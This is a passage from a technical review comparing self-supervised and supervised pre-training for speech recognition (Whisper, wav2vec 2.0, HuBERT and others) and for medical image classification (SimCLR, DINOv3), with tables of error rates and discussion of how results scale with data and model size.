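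Their cleanest experiment pre-trained every network on 450 hours of unlabelled audio and varied only the source of that audio. They then fine-tuned each network on ten hours of transcribed TED talks and tested it on audiobooks. The error was 23.1% after pre-training on TED talks alone. Replacing a quarter of the talks with audiobooks cut it to 16.0%, and replacing three quarters cut it to 14.2%. With audiobooks alone it rose to 15.7%, probably because the pre-training audio no longer included any talks like those used for fine-tuning.

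A small amount of target audio doesn't help much. When Hsu and colleagues added ten hours of audiobooks to the 450 hours of talks, the error fell only from 23.1% to 21.8%. It fell to 18.8% with 100 hours and to 13.2% with 960 hours.

Pre-training on more varied sources also helped on sources absent from training. After fine-tuning on ten hours of telephone calls, networks pre-trained on talks or audiobooks alone had errors of 44% to 46% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The error was 34% to 38% with two pre-training sources and 31% with all three. The number of hours rose with the number of sources, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement.

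In a larger experiment, a network with 300 million parameters was pre-trained on audiobooks, telephone calls and Common Voice. Its error on one set of telephone calls was 13.0% after fine-tuning on transcribed audiobooks and 7.7% after fine-tuning on transcribed calls. An earlier supervised network, trained only on transcribed audiobooks, had an error of 27.5%. Pre-training therefore closed 73% of the gap between 27.5% and 7.7%, and between 66% and 73% of the equivalent gap across three telephone tests. These figures overstate the value of the unlabelled calls, because the first network was also pre-trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, while the supervised network had no pre-training.

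### Whisper and networks with similar LibriSpeech errors

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead trained OpenAI's Whisper without a self-supervised stage. They collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web and trained a Transformer to predict the transcripts from the audio. They then tested it on standard datasets without fine-tuning.

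The largest Whisper model and a wav2vec 2.0 network fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. On 13 other test sets, 12 of them from other sources, the large Whisper model averaged 12.8% and the wav2vec network 29.3%. The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, had a higher error rate than the wav2vec network on the clean recordings, at 7.6%, but a lower average on the other 13 sets, at 25.4%.

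This comparison is weak evidence that supervised pre-training is better, because the data and the objective changed together. Whisper had about 700 times as much transcribed audio, from far more sources. Radford and colleagues also published the error rates of other networks on the same tests, and these help to separate the causes:

| Network | Unlabelled audio | Transcribed audio | LibriSpeech error | Average error on the 13 other sets |
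|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text Transformer | None | LibriSpeech | 3.3% | 38.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 3.3% | 33.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 2.7% | 29.3% |
| Robust wav2vec 2.0 Large | Audiobooks, calls, Common Voice | LibriSpeech | 2.6% | 23.7% |
| NVIDIA Conformer | None | A mixture of datasets | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Whisper Large V2 | None | 680,000 hours from the web | 2.7% | 12.8% |

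The first two rows are the closest to a controlled comparison. Both networks were trained only on LibriSpeech and had the same error on it, but the self-supervised one made 14% fewer errors on other datasets. The architectures differ, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

The main change between the third and fourth rows is broader unlabelled audio, which removes about a third of the gap to Whisper. Error fell by 30% to 34% on the four tests of telephone calls and Common Voice recordings, sources that were in the new pre-training audio, and by 9% to 21% on the eight tests from other sources.

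NVIDIA's supervised network did about as well as Whisper after training on a mixture of labelled datasets. Some of the tests probably come from the same datasets as its training audio, so its average score isn't purely an out-of-distribution result. Still, the result suggests that for supervised training, getting transcripts from many sources matters more than matching Whisper's 680,000 hours.

Much of Whisper's lead may also come from its knowledge of text. Its decoder works as a language model, while the wav2vec networks in the table transcribed speech without one. Hsu and colleagues gave what appears to be the same robust network a simple language model built from text typical of each target source. Its error was then 9.8% on the Switchboard telephone calls and 5.4% on TED talks, compared with 19.8% and 9.2% without one in the Whisper paper. Whisper's error was 13.8% and 4.0%. The papers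 cleaned up the transcripts differently before scoring them, so small differences mean little, but the language model clearly matters a great deal. Radford and colleagues say it is unclear how much of Whisper's robustness comes from its encoder, which processes the audio, and how much from its decoder.

Whisper also did worse than self-supervised networks on one multilingual test, speeches from the European Parliament. Its error was 13.6%, compared with 10.6% for XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. XLS-R's pre-training data probably included such speeches, and it had plenty of transcribed ones for fine-tuning. Whisper did better on audiobooks in several languages (7.3% against 10.9%), where XLS-R had only ten hours of transcripts per language for fine-tuning.

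### More transcripts and larger networks

To measure the effect of data, Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized Whisper networks on samples of the collection:

| Hours of transcribed audio | Average error, English | Average error, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

Assuming a power law between error and number of hours, with no error floor, the English exponent is 0.54 over the first fourfold increase in hours and 0.04 over the last 12.5-fold increase. The multilingual exponent falls from 0.35 to 0.09 over the same increases.

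Network size had a similar effect. Average error on the 13 English sets fell from 25.4% with 39 million parameters to 14.8% with 244 million, 13.0% with 769 million and 12.9% with 1.55 billion. The last doubling still helped in other languages, for example lowering the error on Estonian parliamentary speech from 38.2% to 33.3%.

The English curve may be flattening because there is little left to gain. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers working without computer assistance beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. Some recordings are unclear even to people, and some reference transcripts contain mistakes, so the measured error can't fall to zero. The networks may also have been too small, or trained too briefly, to make full use of the data.

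*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) extended supervised scaling to 18 billion parameters, using up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. Average error on six English datasets fell from 12.1% with 250 million parameters to 6.3% with 9 billion. This drop corresponds to a parameter exponent of about 0.18, but between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters the exponent was only 0.08. The training collection combines 25 public datasets, so these six tests are probably closer to ID than to OOD.

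Adding more data from the same mixture of recordings soon stopped helping supervised training. With a network of 1 billion parameters, error in several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, hardly fell between 22,000 and 180,000 hours. When Chen and colleagues added another 180,000 hours from a new source, YouTube, with the same kind of labels, error in these languages fell sharply.

Their test on Quechua, a language absent from training, is more clearly OOD. Without transcribed Quechua examples in the input, larger networks did no better. The smallest network got 36.9% of characters wrong and the largest 41.3%. With three examples, the error rates fell to 34.5% for the smallest and 28.1% for the largest. Scale improved the network's ability to use examples of a new language, which a test without examples would not have shown.

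### Why transcripts saturate less than class labels

A transcript is a much longer and more varied target than a category label. Suppose a 30-second recording contains 75 words, and each word adds 6 bits of information to the words before it. The transcript then carries 450 bits. An ImageNet label, which is one of 1,000 equally common categories, carries about 10 bits. The six heart labels together carry less than 1 bit, because nearly every heart recording shows none of the six disorders.

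As in translation, the transcript depends on nearly the whole input, so a network that ignores two seconds of speech will miss words. To tell similar words apart, the network must represent most of the speech sounds of a language, and any other transcription task needs the same sounds.

The speech results conflict with the image results less than they seem to. Nearly all the tests of Whisper and OWLS measure transcription or translation, which the networks had already learned to do. Only the domain changed, as it did for the English-to-German translation networks, whose loss also fell smoothly on new sources. By contrast, the performance of Abnar and colleagues' image networks levelled off on tasks with new categories.

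Pre-training on transcripts should have the same problem as pre-training on class labels when a task depends on information the transcripts omit. Two people who say the same sentence have the same transcript, so training rewards a network for ignoring the speaker's voice. Speaker recognition or emotion recognition would therefore be a better test for saturation than another set of audiobooks.

### Recent speech encoders

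Comparisons from 2026 mostly fit this account, although the encoders they use differ in training data as well as objective. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Whisper's encoder outperformed the self-supervised encoders HuBERT and WavLM at answering spoken questions, and suggests that training on transcripts brings its features closer to the meaning of text. In *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026), a self-supervised encoder tended to beat Whisper's on LibriSpeech when both fed a language model, but the self-supervised encoder could draw on all its layers.

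Self-supervision had a clearer advantage when voices overlapped. In *The Voice on the Line* (2026), adding WavLM to a system for calls and meetings cut its error from 11.44% to 10.55%. Whisper's encoder, now trained on 5 million hours, and a self-supervised encoder trained on 4.5 million hours helped less or not at all. WavLM was trained on only 94,000 hours, but its pre-training task was to describe the main speaker in overlapping speech. The match between the pre-training task and the final one evidently mattered more than the number of hours or the use of labels.

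Kutsakov, Maximenko and colleagues (2025), in *GigaAM*, offer a better-controlled test of what pre-training adds to a fixed set of transcripts. They fine-tuned one network design, with 240 million parameters, on 2,000 hours of transcribed Russian or on a fraction of them. The unlabelled audio came to 100,000 hours for their main method. These are word error rates:

| Pre-training | 2,000 hours | 200 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |
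|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 21.1% | 76.8% | |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| HuBERT | 3.7% | 5.2% | 8.5% | 16.7% |
| HuBERT-CTC | 3.4% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.4% |

Pre-training helped modestly with 2,000 hours of transcripts and enormously with 20. The last row, HuBERT-CTC, isn't purely self-supervised, because its targets come from a network that had already learned from all 2,000 transcribed hours. Its result with "2 hours" therefore depends on many more labels than that. Adding unlabelled audio beyond 6,000 hours hardly improved it, perhaps because it had by then copied most of what the other network had learned. The tests came from the same datasets as the transcripts, so they measure how much pre-training reduces the need for labels, not OOD performance.

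Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) measured OOD performance directly in *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*. They pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 Transformers on 471,000 hours of audio, selected mostly from Finnish radio and television, and compared them with earlier networks of the same design pre-trained on 158,000 hours of mostly clean talk radio. The old and new networks performed about equally on the sources of the fine-tuning transcripts. On other broadcasts, the new networks made 9% to 13% fewer errors at all three model sizes. These test broadcasts came from the same archive as the new pre-training audio, so this is another gain from unlabelled audio close to the target.

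Increasing model size also helped more on unfamiliar sources. Going from 317 million to 965 million parameters lowered the error on everyday Finnish, one of the fine-tuning sources, only from 16.8% to 16.3%, but lowered it on Common Voice, an unfamiliar source, from 6.2% to 3.9%. The benefit of size depended on the architecture, however. A Conformer, which adds convolutions to the Transformer, got worse at the largest size on both everyday Finnish and the broadcasts.

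In *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues (2026) got better speech recognition by pre-training on only the longest unlabelled utterances, about half of the data, than by using all of it. They conclude that length matters more than diversity or quantity. This may not hold when the audio source changes as much as it does between TED talks and telephone calls.

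Developers can combine the two kinds of pre-training. Radford and colleagues estimated that Whisper's error in a language halves with every 16-fold increase in transcribed audio, but most languages in its training data had less than 1,000 hours. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) therefore first pre-trains models of up to 7 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of speech using self-supervision, then fine-tunes them on about 121,000 transcribed hours in nearly 1,700 languages.

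### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

Labels are scarce in medical imaging. *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification* (Azizi, Mustafa et al., 2021) used 454,295 photographs of skin conditions but had only 15,340 labelled cases for training. It also used the CheXpert X-rays, whose labels a program had extracted from radiologists' reports.

Their self-supervised method was SimCLR, which matches altered copies of one image. They applied it first to ImageNet and then to the medical images, without labels in either case. For skin they added a step that matches different photographs of the same patient, so that the network learns to ignore angle and lighting. Finally they fine-tuned every network on the labelled medical images:

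| Pre-training | Skin conditions (accuracy) | Chest X-rays (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 63.4% | 0.763 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | 66.4% | 0.767 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet then medical images | 69.4% | 0.773 |
| The same, with patient matching | 70.0% | |
| Labels, ImageNet-21K (a different, larger network) | 68.5% | 0.772 |

The first two rows use the same network and pictures and differ only in the training objective. Self-supervision added 3.0 points on skin and 0.005 on X-rays. The remaining 3.6 points on skin came from the medical photographs, patient matching and longer training, so the objective alone accounts for a little less than half of the headline gain of 6.7 points.

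The last row supports the view that the breadth of labels matters. Supervised pre-training on 14 million non-medical pictures in nearly 22,000 categories recovered most of the loss on skin images and nearly all of it on X-rays. The network also had about 60% more parameters, which may have helped.

Azizi and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned networks, without further training, on new X-rays from the NIH collection and new skin photographs from skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Cancers were far more common in the clinic data, and the diagnoses came from biopsies. The advantage of self-supervised pre-training was larger on the NIH X-rays than on CheXpert, and the skin results followed a similar trend.

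This result is encouraging for developers, because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. It is less clear evidence about the training objective, because the self-supervised networks were also trained on many more medical images than the supervised ones. Self-supervision on ImageNet alone improved performance on the NIH X-rays, but less than self-supervision on CheXpert did, so both the objective and the images seem to have contributed.

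With patient matching, one network needed only 20% of the labelled skin cases, and another 30%, to perform as well as a network that was pre-trained with supervision on ImageNet and used all the cases.

### Larger encoders on medical images

A larger network helped on skin images but hardly at all on X-rays. With SimCLR pre-training on both ImageNet and medical images, going from the smallest ResNet to one with about ten times the parameters raised skin accuracy from 63.4% to 68.3%. On the CheXpert X-rays, the AUC rose only from 0.767 to 0.769. Errors in CheXpert's automatically extracted labels may limit the score any network can reach.

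Newer self-supervised encoders give similarly mixed results. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tests DINOv3 networks of several sizes on medical classification, segmentation and registration (aligning two scans). Neither a larger network nor a higher image resolution reliably improved performance. However, larger networks were generally better at classifying three-dimensional CT scans, though not every increase in size helped. On some segmentation tasks, such as outlining tumours in the lung, DINOv3's features performed nearly as well as nnU-Net, a strong method designed for medical images.

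These tests don't show that self-supervised scaling fails on medical images. The smaller DINOv3 networks learned by imitating the 7-billion-parameter one, so they may have much of what it learned, which would shrink the differences between sizes. DINOv3 also learned mostly from ordinary photographs. A fair test of scaling would involve pre-training networks of several sizes from scratch on medical images and testing them on images from new hospitals.

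Higher resolution does not always improve classification much, even where fine detail matters to a radiologist. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares X-rays at 512 and 1,024 pixels a side. Training a DINOv3 Transformer at the higher resolution took 6.7 times as long and changed its AUC by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. A convolutional version took 3.5 times as long and gained at most 0.7 points. DINOv3 generally kept its lead over other kinds of pre-training at the higher resolution, so a developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from choosing a better pre-trained network than from raising the resolution.
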